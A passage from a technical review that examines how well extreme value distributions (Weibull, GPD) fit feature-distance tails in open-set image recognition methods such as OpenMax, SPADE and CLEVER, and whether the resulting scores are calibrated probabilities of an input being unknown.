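Two theoretical results are more encouraging. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that when classes are well separated in the input data, training can produce both approximate collapse and a small test error. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) bounds the difference between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the whole population by a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the class. For 1,300 images, 1/√n is about 0.03, but the bound depends on the constant.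 The bound also applies to the variance, which is an average over all images, so the twenty largest distances could still differ greatly even if the variances are close.

There seem to be few published comparisons of training and held-out distances to class means. The closest evidence comes from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an image was in a network's training set. These attacks can succeed only if the network responds differently to training images than to other images.

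*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) compares training and held-out losses. It fits a normal curve to the held-out losses, using a spread set by the training losses, and measures the largest gap between this curve and the held-out data on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.87 for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.14 when the network was trained with a defence against membership inference attacks. Held-out losses can also have a much heavier tail than training losses. Losses depend on the same logits that OpenMax uses, although they are not distances.

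*Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) examines distances from an image's features to the running averages stored in batch normalization layers, rather than to class means. Many networks contain these layers, which compute the averages from features during training. In some of these layers, a clear boundary separated the distances for training images from those for other images.

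Even a small gap between training and new distances would matter if distances vary little within a class. In the model with 4,096 independent coordinates, training distances average about 64 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the fitted tail starts at about 65.5. If new images of the class were 5% farther away, their average distance would be 67.2, more than four standard deviations above the training average. About 99% of them would lie beyond the start of the fitted tail, and about 90% would be farther away than every training image. If they were 1% farther away, about 11% would lie beyond the start of the tail, compared with 1.5% if there were no gap.

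In small classes, the class mean produces a gap of this kind even without any contraction by the network. Each training image pulls the mean towards itself, which shortens its own distance. For n independent training images, new distances are larger by a factor of about √[(n + 1)/(n − 1)], a difference of 0.08% for 1,300 images but 5% for 20.

Real features are less uniform than this model assumes. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied 44 image models and linked the uneven performance of a popular distance-based detector to strong variations in the lengths of feature vectors, which violate the assumption that features are normally distributed. These variations spread the distances out, so a given percentage change in distance matters less. If the standard deviation were 6.4 instead of 0.7, a 5% increase in all distances would raise the share of new images beyond the start of the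 tail from 1.5% to about 6%. Known images would then look extreme four times as often as they should, a substantial error but not a complete failure.

### The effect of keeping only correct classifications

OpenMax excludes misclassified training images from both the class mean and the tail fit. This makes sense for the mean, since these images may have unusual activation vectors, but it probably also removes some of the most distant images from the tail.

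Of the 1,300 training images in Bendale and Boult's example class, the network misclassified 76. In the worst case, these are the 76 images farthest from the mean. The tail would then be fitted to the 77th to 96th farthest images, and nearly 6% of the class would lie beyond the largest distance in the fit. The real effect is presumably smaller, because misclassified images need not be the most distant ones. C²T-OpenMax selects images more strictly, requiring a probability above 0.8.

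New images do not go through this selection. The network classified 94% of the example class's training images correctly, but only about 57% of ImageNet's validation images. This comparison is inexact because one class may not be typical. For the other 43% of validation images, the highest-scoring class is wrong, so OpenMax measures the distance from the wrong class's mean. Bendale and Boult observe that OpenMax often rejects such images, especially those that show several objects. They see this as a useful by-product, and it does help catch mistakes. But these images belong to known classes, so a high outlier score is not simply a high probability that the class is unknown.

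### Fitting to held-out images

Fitting the curve to images held out of training can remove the mismatch for known classes if those images resemble future inputs, because their distances include the effects of imperfect generalisation. The same selection should also apply to the fitting images and the future inputs. If the curve is meant for every image that the network assigns to a class, the fit should include images wrongly assigned to that class.

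The main drawback of using held-out distances is that they require more data. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a tail of 20 would be 40% of them. If only correctly classified images were kept, about 29 per class would remain on average, and a tail of 20 would be over two thirds of them. A 1.5% tail would contain less than one image per class. Getting 20 held-out distances in the top 1.5% would require about 1,300 held-out images per class, as many as the entire training set provides. Setting aside a tenth of the training images would give 130 per class, of which 20 are 15%, and would leave fewer images for training the network.

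Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently. It divides the training images into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part left out. Each image's distance can then be computed with a network that was not trained on it. But this takes five times the computation, and the distances come from five different feature spaces, none exactly the same as the final network's.

An easier approach is to pool the classes by dividing each held-out distance by a typical distance for its class and fitting a single tail to all 50,000 validation images. The top 1.5% would contain 750 values, and the standard error of ξ would fall from 0.22 to about 0.04. This assumes that the tails of all classes have the same shape after rescaling, which may well be false. But twenty distances per class are too few to estimate the differences in shape reliably, so pooling may discard little usable information.

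Bendale and Boult used held-out images to choose the tail size, but not to fit the curves. Choosing the tail size this way may have offset part of the mismatch between training and new images. When training distances are too short, the curve rises too early and OpenMax rejects too many known images. A smaller tail starts farther out, so the curve rises later. The drop in performance on known images for tails larger than 20 could therefore reflect this mismatch as much as the failure of the extreme value approximation for larger tails.

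Held-out images usually come from the same source as the training images, so fitting the curve to them does not account for later changes in the inputs. For example, a wildlife classifier trained and checked on daytime photographs may place every night photograph of a known species far from that species' class mean. A curve fitted to held-out daytime photographs would be more accurate for daytime use, but it would still score the night photographs as likely unknowns.

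## Does the Weibull fit the tails that have been measured?

A Weibull curve can be fitted to any set of distinct distances, so one has to compare the curve with the data to see whether it fits well. Researchers have done this for several kinds of scores, but very rarely for the class-mean distances that OpenMax uses.

### Plots and tests

The simplest check is a quantile plot, which plots the i-th smallest of the k tail values against the i/(k + 1) quantile of the fitted distribution. If the fit is good, the points lie close to the diagonal. The points farthest out vary the most, however. The largest of 20 exponential excesses with mean 1 falls between 1.8 and 6.7 in 95% of samples, so a top point far from the diagonal is only weak evidence of a poor fit.

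A stability plot relies on the fact that if a GPD describes the excesses over some threshold, a GPD with the same ξ describes the excesses over every higher threshold. One can therefore refit the GPD at rising thresholds and look for a range where the estimate of ξ stays level. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they will look fairly level even when the model is wrong. The method does not work for the Weibull's κ, because the excesses of a Weibull over a higher threshold are not Weibull unless κ = 1.

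C2AE chooses its threshold from the mean-excess plot, which should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ) where a GPD holds. The line is flat for an exponential tail and has slope −1/2 for a uniform one. Points at the right-hand end average only a few excesses, and with five exponential excesses the standard error is 45% of the mean.

Formal tests replace the visual judgement with a number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak at both ends, where the fitted cumulative curve F and the data's own cumulative curve Fₖ both approach 0 or 1 and the gap between them tends to be small. The Anderson–Darling test uses

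A² = k ∫ (Fₖ − F)² / [F(1 − F)] dF,

where the denominator gives more weight to both ends.

### Critical values for a fitted curve

The standard critical values assume a curve specified before seeing the data. Fitting the curve to the same data brings it closer to those data than the true curve is, so the standard test rejects far too rarely.

Estimating both Weibull parameters from the 20 values being tested lowers the critical gap for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level from the standard 29 percentage points to about 19. It lowers the critical value for the Anderson–Darling test from about 2.5 to about 0.7. A nominal 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that used the standard value would reject a true Weibull in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

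The difference can determine whether a bad fit is rejected. In the earlier exponential example, a Weibull fitted without a shift put 23% of its probability below the edge of the tail, where there were no data. The corrected test rejects the fit because of this 23-point gap, but the standard test does not.

A parametric bootstrap gives correct critical values for any family. It draws many artificial samples from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each, and records the gap between each sample and its refitted curve. A gap in the real data that exceeds 95% of these suggests a poor fit.

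Even a corrected test has little power with 20 distances. The best-fitting Weibull for uniform excesses was off by about 8 points, well below the 19 needed to reject it. That threshold falls to 8 points only at about 120 distances. If the test doesn't reject the Weibull with 20 distances, the tail could therefore still either stop abruptly or never end.

### Face-recognition scores

In the meta-recognition paper, Scheirer and colleagues compared three distributions on real data by error rate instead of by fit. They used scores from two face-recognition algorithms, labelled C and G, in a public set from NIST, the US standards institute. In 517 tests each, C ranked the wrong person first 55 times and G 81 times. They varied the confidence level δ and plotted how often the method predicted success for a failed recognition against how often it predicted failure for a correct one.

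The Weibull and the reversed Weibull gave similar curves, and the general GEV family did worse. Scheirer and colleagues say this confirms that the Weibull is the most suitable distribution, because most recognition scores are bounded.

However, the GEV family contains the reversed Weibull, so its best fit to the same scores must have at least as high a likelihood. A worse fit to those scores therefore cannot explain why the GEV performed worse. A more likely reason is noise in the estimate of its extra parameter. Even if the 74 scores in each fit followed a GEV distribution exactly, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.08. Errors of that size greatly change the cut-off for an outlier at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁸. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the cut-off is 8.4 when ξ = −0.1, 18.4 when ξ = 0, and 53 when ξ = 0.1. Whether the same top score counts as an outlier could therefore change from one test to the next.

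The Weibull and its mirror image predicted about equally well, which also counts against the boundedness argument. Only the mirror image has an upper limit, so the experiment was apparently insensitive to the feature that is supposed to decide between them. The samples are also small, so a false-success rate of 10% corresponds to five or six cases for C and eight for G.

### Simulated points in two dimensions

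Vignotto and Engelke directly checked the prediction that ξ = −1/p. They drew 600 training points from three two-dimensional normal distributions and 800 test points from the same three and a fourth, unknown class. For each test point, they estimated ξ from the distances to its 20 nearest training points. The estimates for known points clustered near −1/2, the predicted value for p = 2, while those for unknown points were much closer to zero.

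This result confirms the volume argument in a case built to satisfy it, with smooth densities and few dimensions. It also shows that the estimate measures separation at the available sample size, not the true endpoint. Normal distributions extend over the whole plane, so the endpoint is zero even for the unknown points, and their estimates would also move to −1/2 with unlimited data. The contrast between known and unknown points would be harder to see in deep features, because the predicted value for known points is only −0.05 in 20 dimensions.

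In the same simulation, the extreme value machine had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown point gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen known one. Vignotto and Engelke's GPD classifier, which uses the ξ estimates, had an AUC of 0.997. Their GEV classifier, which fits a reversed Weibull to the negated distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour, had an AUC of 0.999.

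The extreme value machine failed here because the unknown class lay closest to a known class that was far from the other two. Points in that isolated class have large half-distances to other classes, so the machine draws a wide boundary around them and accepts unknown points inside it. A perfect fit to the half-distances would have produced the same mistake. The AUC of 0.999 does not validate the reversed Weibull either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and any increasing function of the nearest distance would give the same value.

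### SPADE and distances to near neighbours

A more recent method uses the GPD in the feature space of modern networks. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, introduce SPADE, which turns a trained classifier into one that can decline to answer. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, and adversarial samples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer.) SPADE takes feature vectors from the layer before the logits, scales them to length 1, and proceeds class by class:

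1. Measure the distance from each training image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
2. Keep the distances above a threshold t.
3. Fit a GPD to them by maximum likelihood.
4. For a new input that the network assigns to the class, measure the same kind of distance and abstain if it lies beyond the fitted curve's 1 − τ point.

Atienza and colleagues considered block maxima but found the fits sensitive to the number and size of the blocks. They used the GPD instead, which avoids the main objection to OpenMax's Weibull, although they still call the fitted models GEV models.

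The theory assumes that the largest of these distances have an extreme value limit. The appendix correctly lists this convergence as the key assumption, but the main text presents it as true by definition. The meaning of τ is also unclear. A GPD describes only distances above t. If 10% of a class's distances exceed t and τ is 0.05, then 5% of that 10%, or 0.5% of known inputs, lie beyond the cut-off. A curve fitted only to known images cannot establish how often the classifier rejects inputs from outside the training distribution, though Atienza and colleagues state that it does so with probability 1 − τ.

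The proved guarantee concerns adversarial changes. It assumes that the network's feature map is Lipschitz with constant K, so a change of length ε in the input moves the feature vector by at most Kε. Suppose that an attacker alters a training image of class c until the network assigns it to class c′:

- If SPADE accepts the altered image, its feature vector lies within some distance a of a training image of c′, where a is the cut-off for c′.
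- With probability 1 − τ, the original feature vector was at least a distance b from that training image, where b comes from a second extreme value model, for the smallest distances between the two classes.
- The attack therefore moved the feature vector by at least b − a, so ε is at least (b − a)/K.

SPADE thus catches any class-changing alteration smaller than (b − a)/K with probability at least 1 − τ. The geometric argument is sound, but the probability depends on how accurate the two fitted tails are. The second model also has to describe the smallest distance over all pairs, because an attacker can choose a target image that is close. Atienza and colleagues describe it that way in the text, but their formula is for the distance between one random pair.

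They checked some of these ingredients on data. For a ResNet, an image classifier, on small CIFAR-10 images, K was about 14 to 16 near the training images. The guaranteed range for a representative image was about 0.0017. Their main attack tests used amplitudes from 0.001 to 0.004. If these are changes to each pixel value, as is usual for the attack they used, even the smallest can have a total length of about 0.055 over the 3,072 values in an image. Attacks of that size are far outside the guaranteed range, so success against them would not test the theorem.

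The check on the tail itself is weaker. For one class of CIFAR-100, Atienza and colleagues refitted the GPD to random subsets of the training data and found that ξ and the scale changed little. This shows that the estimates are repeatable, but not that the GPD fits well, because the parameters of a badly fitting curve also stabilize as data accumulate. Atienza and colleagues report no quantile plot or goodness-of-fit test, and they don't count how many new images from known classes fall beyond the 1 − τ point.

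SPADE's detection results can be compared with those of KNN, a detector that uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image and doesn't fit a tail. The table gives results for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with unknown images from five other data sets. The last column is the share of known images that SPADE rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

| Unknown images | AUC, KNN | AUC, SPADE | Known images rejected by SPADE |
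|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 62.8% | 61.9% | 85% |
| NINCO | 79.3% | 78.0% | 61% |
| iNaturalist | 84.6% | 85.3% | 45% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 95.9% | 25% |
| OpenImages-O | 86.4% | 85.8% | 46% |

KNN did slightly better on four of the five sets. Atienza and colleagues suggest that SPADE's fits suffer because each uses only one class's data, ten to a hundred times less than KNN uses. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUCs differed by less than one point, mostly in SPADE's favour. With a vision transformer, SPADE led by 7.5 points when CIFAR-100 images were known and CIFAR-10 images unknown.

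When the CIFAR-100 training set was reduced, SPADE's performance stayed stable down to about 1% of the data, while KNN's deteriorated. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 1% leaves five. Five distances are too few to estimate the shape of a tail, so something other than an accurate tail must explain the stable performance.

### Similarities in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar feature vectors to two altered views of the same image and dissimilar ones to views of different images. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* examines the highest cosine similarities between different images and is the clearest published check of a tail shape in learned features. Besides the estimate of ξ = −0.39, it includes a quantile plot in which the GPD's points stay close to the diagonal, while the exponential's points bend away from it at the top.

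For vectors of length 1, a high similarity is a small distance, so this is the tail that the extreme value machine fits, not the one that OpenMax fits. If the similarities approach 1 as the volume argument predicts, ξ is −2/m for features of m dimensions, and −0.39 corresponds to about five dimensions, which would be encouragingly low. However, a GPD fitted to the upper half of a normal sample gives almost the same ξ, about −0.38, although a normal distribution has no endpoint. A stability plot would help to show whether the −0.39 reflects a real endpoint. The data are also one pooled tail from one network, and according to the paper, a bound on the similarities does not force the Weibull type.

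A second experiment compared how well the extreme value types predict a view's partner among 511 candidates. The usual softmax corresponds to a Gumbel model. The alternative blends the similarity s with −log(1 − s), which corresponds to a Weibull-type endpoint at s = 1. Across three image data sets and two network sizes, the best weight on the endpoint term was between about 0.33 and 0.50. On held-out batches, the blend raised the typical probability given to the true partner by 25% to 43%. Adding a Fréchet term gave no measurable improvement. When the experimenters selected the 64 most similar wrong candidates from increasingly large pools, the best weight on the endpoint term moved towards 1, as expected if the endpoint matters more farther into the tail.

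This evidence is less direct than a fit test. A true partner usually has a similarity close to 1, so a function that rises steeply there may favour it regardless of the shape of the other similarities' tail. An intermediate weight also means neither pure model was best.

### CLEVER and true block maxima

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied the block-maximum theorem to data that have real blocks. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how much an image can change before a network's answer changes. Computing it requires the largest gradient norm, a measure of how quickly the network's output can change, within a small ball around the image. They drew 1,024 random points in the ball, kept the largest norm, and repeated this 500 times. They fitted a reversed Weibull to the 500 maxima and used its upper endpoint as the estimate of the largest norm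 in the ball.

Each fit therefore uses 512,000 independent draws from one distribution. A class with 1,300 training images would supply only one block of the size used in these fits.

Weng and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every fit, for 11 networks, three choices of target class and two distance measures. Depending on the setting, 93.3% to 100% of the fits passed at the 5% level, and they concluded that the reversed Weibull fits well. But they had estimated its three parameters from the same 500 maxima they tested it on, and they mention no correction for this. Without one, the test is too lenient. With 500 values, the standard test allows a gap of about 6 percentage points between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, whereas a test corrected for only two fitted parameters would allow about 4.

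The results suggest that the test was too lenient. A valid test at the 5% level should reject a correct model for about 25 of 500 images, but this test rejected none in 40 of the 66 combinations. The five lowest pass rates, 93.3% to 97.6%, all come from one network trained on handwritten digits with a modified activation function. Some of that network's fits must have been poor, because they failed even this lenient test.

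The limit theorem also does not justify using the reversed Weibull for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Weng and colleagues prove in their appendix that the gradient norm of such a network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The same holds for deeper networks. The largest value therefore has positive probability, so the distribution of the maximum has no non-degenerate limit. The reversed Weibull may still approximate maxima of 1,024 draws well, because the number of possible values is enormous.

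### A test for class-mean distances

A search found no published goodness-of-fit tests on distances from deep features to class means. Burghouts and colleagues did the closest work, on hand-designed descriptors, but they tested whole distributions, not tails. Bendale and Boult judged their tail sizes by classification performance. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) suggests that OpenMax may perform poorly because its curves are fitted on the network's training images, and leaves fitting on validation data to future work.

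Without any new training, one could fit OpenMax's Weibull to the 20 largest training distances in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with libMR's usual shift, and compute a bootstrap p-value for each class. If the Weibull were correct, about 50 classes would fail at the 5% level, give or take 14 if the classes are roughly independent. Each test has low power, but 100 failures would be strong evidence against the Weibull.

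Testing the tail of new images requires more held-out data per class than ImageNet offers. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates, train the network on half of the images, and compute the class means from that half only.
2. Measure the distances of the other half, about 3,000 per class. The largest 5% give about 150 exceedances in each class.
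3. Fit the shifted Weibull, a GPD and an exponential to these, and plot ξ against the threshold.
4. Compare the curves by likelihood on exceedances left out of the fit, and test each curve with a bootstrap that repeats the whole procedure.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the training distances.

With 150 exceedances, a corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect gaps of about 7 percentage points between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Pooling the ten classes gives about 1,500 exceedances, enough to check the fit farther into the tail. If the tails resembled the exponential example, about ten excesses would be larger than 5, whereas the Weibull fits with an edge at 1 or 4.17 would predict fewer than one. Step 5 would show whether a poor result comes from the Weibull's shape or from the difference between training and new images. If the Weibull fitted the training distances but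 not the held-out ones, OpenMax would need different data rather than a different distribution.

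## Are the resulting scores calibrated probabilities?

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies observed on new data. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) formally defines an ordinary classifier as calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, it is right on a fraction p of the inputs to which it assigns confidence p. If a score is meant to be the probability that an input is unknown, 70% of the inputs scored 0.7 should come from unknown classes.

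Even a Weibull curve that fits the tail perfectly would not have this property, because it describes a different event. For an input at distance d from a class mean, there are three probabilities to keep apart:

- The tail probability is the chance that a new input from the class lies farther out than d.
- The within-tail probability is the same chance among only those inputs of the class that lie beyond the edge of the tail.
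- The probability of being unknown is the chance that an input found at d comes from a class absent from training.

OpenMax fits its curve only to the tail, so the curve's value at d, called the Weibull value below, estimates one minus the within-tail probability. OpenMax nevertheless uses it to estimate the probability that an input is unknown.

### The missing factor

If k of a class's n distances are in the tail and F is the curve fitted to them, the tail probability at a distance d beyond the edge is

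P(D > d) ≈ (k/n) · [1 − F(d)].

With the 20 largest of 1,300 distances, k/n is about 1.5%. An input in the middle of the tail has a tail probability of about 0.8%, because ten of the 1,300 training images lie farther out. Its Weibull value is about 0.5, but this does not mean that it has an even chance of being an outlier. The Weibull value depends on where the curve starts, and is about 0.4 with either of the shifted starting points in the earlier exponential example.

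Any tail probability computed from a fit to exceedances needs the factor k/n. Vignotto and Engelke include it in their formula, which they apply to the distances from a new input to the training data. OpenMax leaves it out, so its scores depend on the tail size. The table shows this dependence for an input at distance 5 in the exponential example, with curves that fit the excesses exactly.

| Tail size | Edge of the tail | Weibull value at 5 | Tail probability at 5, with the factor k/n |
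|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.87 | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 4.17 | 0.56 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 3.26 | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.91 | 0.7% |

The class and the input are the same in every row, but the Weibull value rises from 0.12 to 0.91. This explains why, as Bendale and Boult observed, larger tails made OpenMax reject more images of every kind. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which uses OpenMax to identify drones by their radio signals, openly treats the tail size as a control for how much probability moves from the known classes to the unknown class, and chooses a value that balances the two kinds of accuracy on validation data.

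A fixed tail size also makes scores hard to compare between classes of different sizes. With a tail of 20, a Weibull value of 0.5 corresponds to a tail probability of 0.8% in a class of 1,300 images but 10% in a class of 100.

Restoring the factor would give a usable tail probability, but not the probability that an input is unknown. Half of all known inputs lie farther from their class mean than the median distance, so one minus the tail probability is above 0.5 for each of them.

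Vignotto and Engelke's GEV classifier avoids the problem because it is fitted to one distance for every training point, so k/n is 1. Rejecting inputs whose fitted probability is below 5% should then reject about 5% of known inputs, if the curve fits and new distances resemble the training distances.

The extreme value machine has no such rule. On the letters data, Rudd and colleagues fitted each curve to half the distances from a training point to the 75 nearest points of other classes. The probability of sample inclusion, Ψ, falls to about 0.5 in the middle of those 75 values, so a new input with this score is farther from the training point than the half-way marks to about 37 points of other classes. On ImageNet, that number is about 17,000. A class's score, the largest Ψ among its points, also tends to rise as the class gains training points, even if every curve is accurate. Vignotto and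 Engelke object that Rudd and colleagues provide no procedure for choosing a threshold that controls how many known inputs the machine rejects.

### From tail probability to the probability of being unknown

Suppose that a system rejects a share r_K of known inputs and a share r_U of unknown ones, and that unknown inputs make up a share π of everything it receives. By Bayes' rule, the share of rejected inputs that are really unknown is

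π·r_U / [π·r_U + (1 − π)·r_K].

Suppose a system rejects 1% of known inputs and 50% of unknown inputs. If 1% of inputs are unknown, then among 10,000 inputs it correctly rejects 50 and wrongly rejects 99, so about 34% of the inputs it rejects are unknown. If half of all inputs are unknown, the figure is 98%, even though the network, fitted curves and threshold are the same.

The same reasoning applies to a single distance. If f is the density of distances for known inputs and g is the density for unknown ones, the odds that an input at d is unknown are

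[π/(1 − π)] · [g(d)/f(d)].

A perfect model of known distances gives only f. In the exponential example, f(5) is 0.0067. If unknown inputs were spread evenly between distances 4 and 14, g(5) would be 0.1. An input at 5 has a Weibull value of 0.56 regardless of how common unknowns are, but its probability of being unknown would be 13% if unknowns were 1% of the inputs and 94% if they were half.

The probability that an input is unknown can even fall as its distance increases. Suppose that half of the inputs are unknown and that these all come from one new class, whose distances are normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5. An input at distance 6 is then unknown with probability 99.7%, but an input at distance 9 is almost certainly known, because distances near 9 are far rarer in the new class than in the known class. Yet the Weibull value rises from 0.84 at distance 6 to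 0.99 at distance 9.

Detection rates vary widely with the source of the unknown inputs. *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues, 2019) fitted Weibull curves to the feature distances of a network trained on pictures of clothing. With the cut-off set to accept about 95% of known validation images, the system rejected 78% of spectrograms of spoken digits but only 31% of photographs of house numbers. If 10% of all inputs were unknown, about 64% of rejections would be correct when the unknowns were spectrograms, and 41% when they were house numbers.

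### OpenMax's second algorithm

OpenMax does not report the Weibull value directly. Its Algorithm 2 combines the values for several classes with the network's logits v₁, …, v_N:

1. Rank the classes by logit and select the α highest. Bendale and Boult found that α = 10 worked best.
2. For each selected class, measure the input's distance to the class mean and turn the Weibull value into a weight ω. Every other class has a weight of 1.
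3. Multiply each logit by its weight.
4. Add up the amounts removed, vᵢ(1 − ωᵢ), and use the sum as the logit of an extra "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all N + 1 logits.
6. Reject the input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

For the class ranked i-th, the paper prints the weight as

ω = 1 − [(α − i)/α] · exp(−(y/λ)^κ),

where y is the shifted distance. The exponential term is close to 1 near the class mean and close to 0 far away, so this formula does the opposite of what OpenMax needs. A very distant input would have a weight of 1, its logit would stay the same, and the unknown class would receive nothing. An image exactly at the mean of its top-ranked class would lose nine tenths of its highest logit.

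This is presumably a misprint. The text accompanying the formula says that the core of the calculation is the Weibull cumulative curve, F = 1 − exp(−(y/λ)^κ), which suggests

ω = 1 − [(α − i)/α] · F.

Later software and papers follow the text. An OpenMax package on PyPI starts the unknown class's score at zero, then takes the top α classes in order and evaluates each class's Weibull cumulative distribution function at the input's distance. *C²T-OpenMax* likewise describes a weight that lowers the known class's score and moves the amount removed to the unknown class.

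The rank factor (α − i)/α is also odd. It is 0.9 for the top class when α = 10, so even an infinitely distant input keeps a tenth of its highest logit. When α = 1, the factor is zero, so OpenMax would never change anything.

Consider an input with logits 10, 4 and 2 and a Weibull value of 0.6 for the top class. Suppose that OpenMax revises only this class and applies the Weibull value in full, without the rank factor. The top logit falls from 10 to 4, and the unknown class gets the other 6. Softmax then gives the unknown class

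e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴ + e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.78.

This 0.78 depends on features of the logits that have nothing to do with how unusual the input is. If one doubles every logit the network produces, for training images and new inputs alike, the Euclidean distances and the fitted scale double too, so the Weibull value stays at 0.6 (apart from the effect of any fixed gap in the fit). If one adds 5 to every logit instead, neither the distances nor the ordinary softmax probabilities change. But OpenMax's output changes in both cases:

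| Original logits | Logits after revision | Logit of the unknown class | Unknown output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 20, 8, 4 | 8, 8, 4 | 12 | 0.96 |
| 15, 9, 7 | 6, 9, 7 | 9 | 0.46 |

In the last row, the unknown class ties with the second known class, which ordinary softmax gives a probability of only 0.2%. At most one of these three outputs can be the correct probability that the input is unknown. Training does nothing to select the right one, because adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax loss.

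The unknown output depends on more than distance from the predicted class, so it can be high even for an input at the centre of its own class. Suppose that the top logit is 10, the next nine are all 4, and the input is at the mean of the top class but far from the other nine means. With α = 10, the rank factors for the second to tenth classes add up to 3.6, so the unknown class receives 4 × 3.6 = 14.4. This exceeds the top logit and makes the unknown output about 0.99. In practice, classes with high logits are often related to the true one, so an input may lie within their tails and lose less of their logits to the unknown class.

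If OpenMax revises only the top class, without the rank factor, the unknown class scores higher than the top class when the Weibull value exceeds 0.5, which is roughly the middle of the tail. As long as no other class has a higher logit, OpenMax would reject about half of the images in the tail, or 0.8% of the training images with a tail size of 20 and 1.9% with a tail size of 50. The tail size therefore sets the false-rejection rate, at least on training images.

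### How users set the threshold

Bendale and Boult considered rejecting inputs with a simple threshold on the Weibull value, for example one that gives 90% of the training data almost no chance of rejection. But they found it "difficult to calibrate an absolute Meta-Recognition threshold" because the right value depends on classes nobody has seen, so they used Algorithm 2, which adjusts the scores continuously. The same problem arises with g and π in Bayes' rule.

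Algorithm 2 still has settings to choose. Bendale and Boult recommend a grid search over ε, η and α to maximise the F-measure on training images and a sample of images from unknown classes. They say the search is meant to set the overall sensitivity, and that no experiment can optimise the threshold over all possible unknowns. This position is sensible, but more modest than their abstract's claim that OpenMax estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class.

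Their supplement includes an unknown image of a subway train that OpenMax classified as a streetcar with a probability of 0.64. Softmax had given 0.52, so OpenMax made the network more confident in a wrong answer. OpenMax also rejected a known image of a mushroom to which softmax had given a probability of 0.999. Single examples like these cannot show whether the probabilities are calibrated, because even a calibrated score is sometimes wrong.

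Later users also chose thresholds from data. Mundt and colleagues had to, because taking the Weibull value literally would have given the wrong rejection rate. Their tails contained 5% of each class's training images, so a cut-off of 0.95 would ideally reject only 0.25% of known images. Rejecting 5% would require a cut-off where the tail begins. *C²T-OpenMax* chooses its threshold by classification accuracy on validation data from known devices only. The detector in pytorch-ood returns the value for the unknown class as an outlier score and leaves the threshold to the user.

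*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, by Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including OpenMax co-creator Boult, makes a stronger claim for its GPD-based method, PostMax. It says that the GPD turns logits into "proper probabilities" that an input belongs to a class. PostMax fits the GPD to the scaled top logits of all correctly classified training images, not only the most extreme ones, so no k/n is missing. But the score is the fitted cumulative curve, so it estimates the share of known images with a lower value. If the fit were perfect, half of all known images would score below 0.5. That is correct for a tail probability, but a known image should not typically have a 50% probability of being known unless the inputs are very hard to tell apart.

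Instead of relying on this reading, Cruz and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest overall accuracy on a validation set of 10,000 known images and 9,800 "surrogate" unknowns, which stand in for real ones. They say the threshold's quality depends mainly on how well the surrogates represent real unknowns and on the proportion of known to unknown inputs.

Their own results show how much the surrogates matter. In one test, they chose thresholds using unknown classes that were easy to tell from the known ones, then applied them to unknown classes that were harder to distinguish. With a vision transformer called Hiera-H, PostMax ranked the images better than the highest softmax probability did, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.73. But its accuracy was only 63.4%, compared with 67.3% for softmax, because the threshold chosen on the easy unknowns did not suit the hard ones.

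### Testing the tail probabilities

Tail probabilities can be tested without any unknown inputs. If they are correct, they are uniformly distributed on new inputs from the known classes: 1% of inputs have a tail probability below 1%, 2% have one below 2%, and so on. A curve fitted to the tail makes predictions only below k/n, which leaves two things to check:

1. The share of held-out inputs beyond the edge of the tail should be k/n.
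2. Among those inputs, the Weibull values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be enough for the first check if the classes were pooled. If each class's tail is 20 of its roughly 1,300 training images, about 770 validation images should lie beyond the edge for their own class, give or take about 28. In the earlier model with 4,096 coordinates, this count would rise to about 5,500 if new images were 1% farther from the class mean. The second check needs an allowance for estimation error, because a curve fitted to twenty distances will give too many values near 0 and 1 even if the tail is Weibull.

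The experimenter should compute the distance to the mean of the true class, even if the network misclassified the image. A separate count using the predicted class would show how misclassification affects the rejection rate in use. Neither count seems to have been published for OpenMax.

### Testing the probability of being unknown

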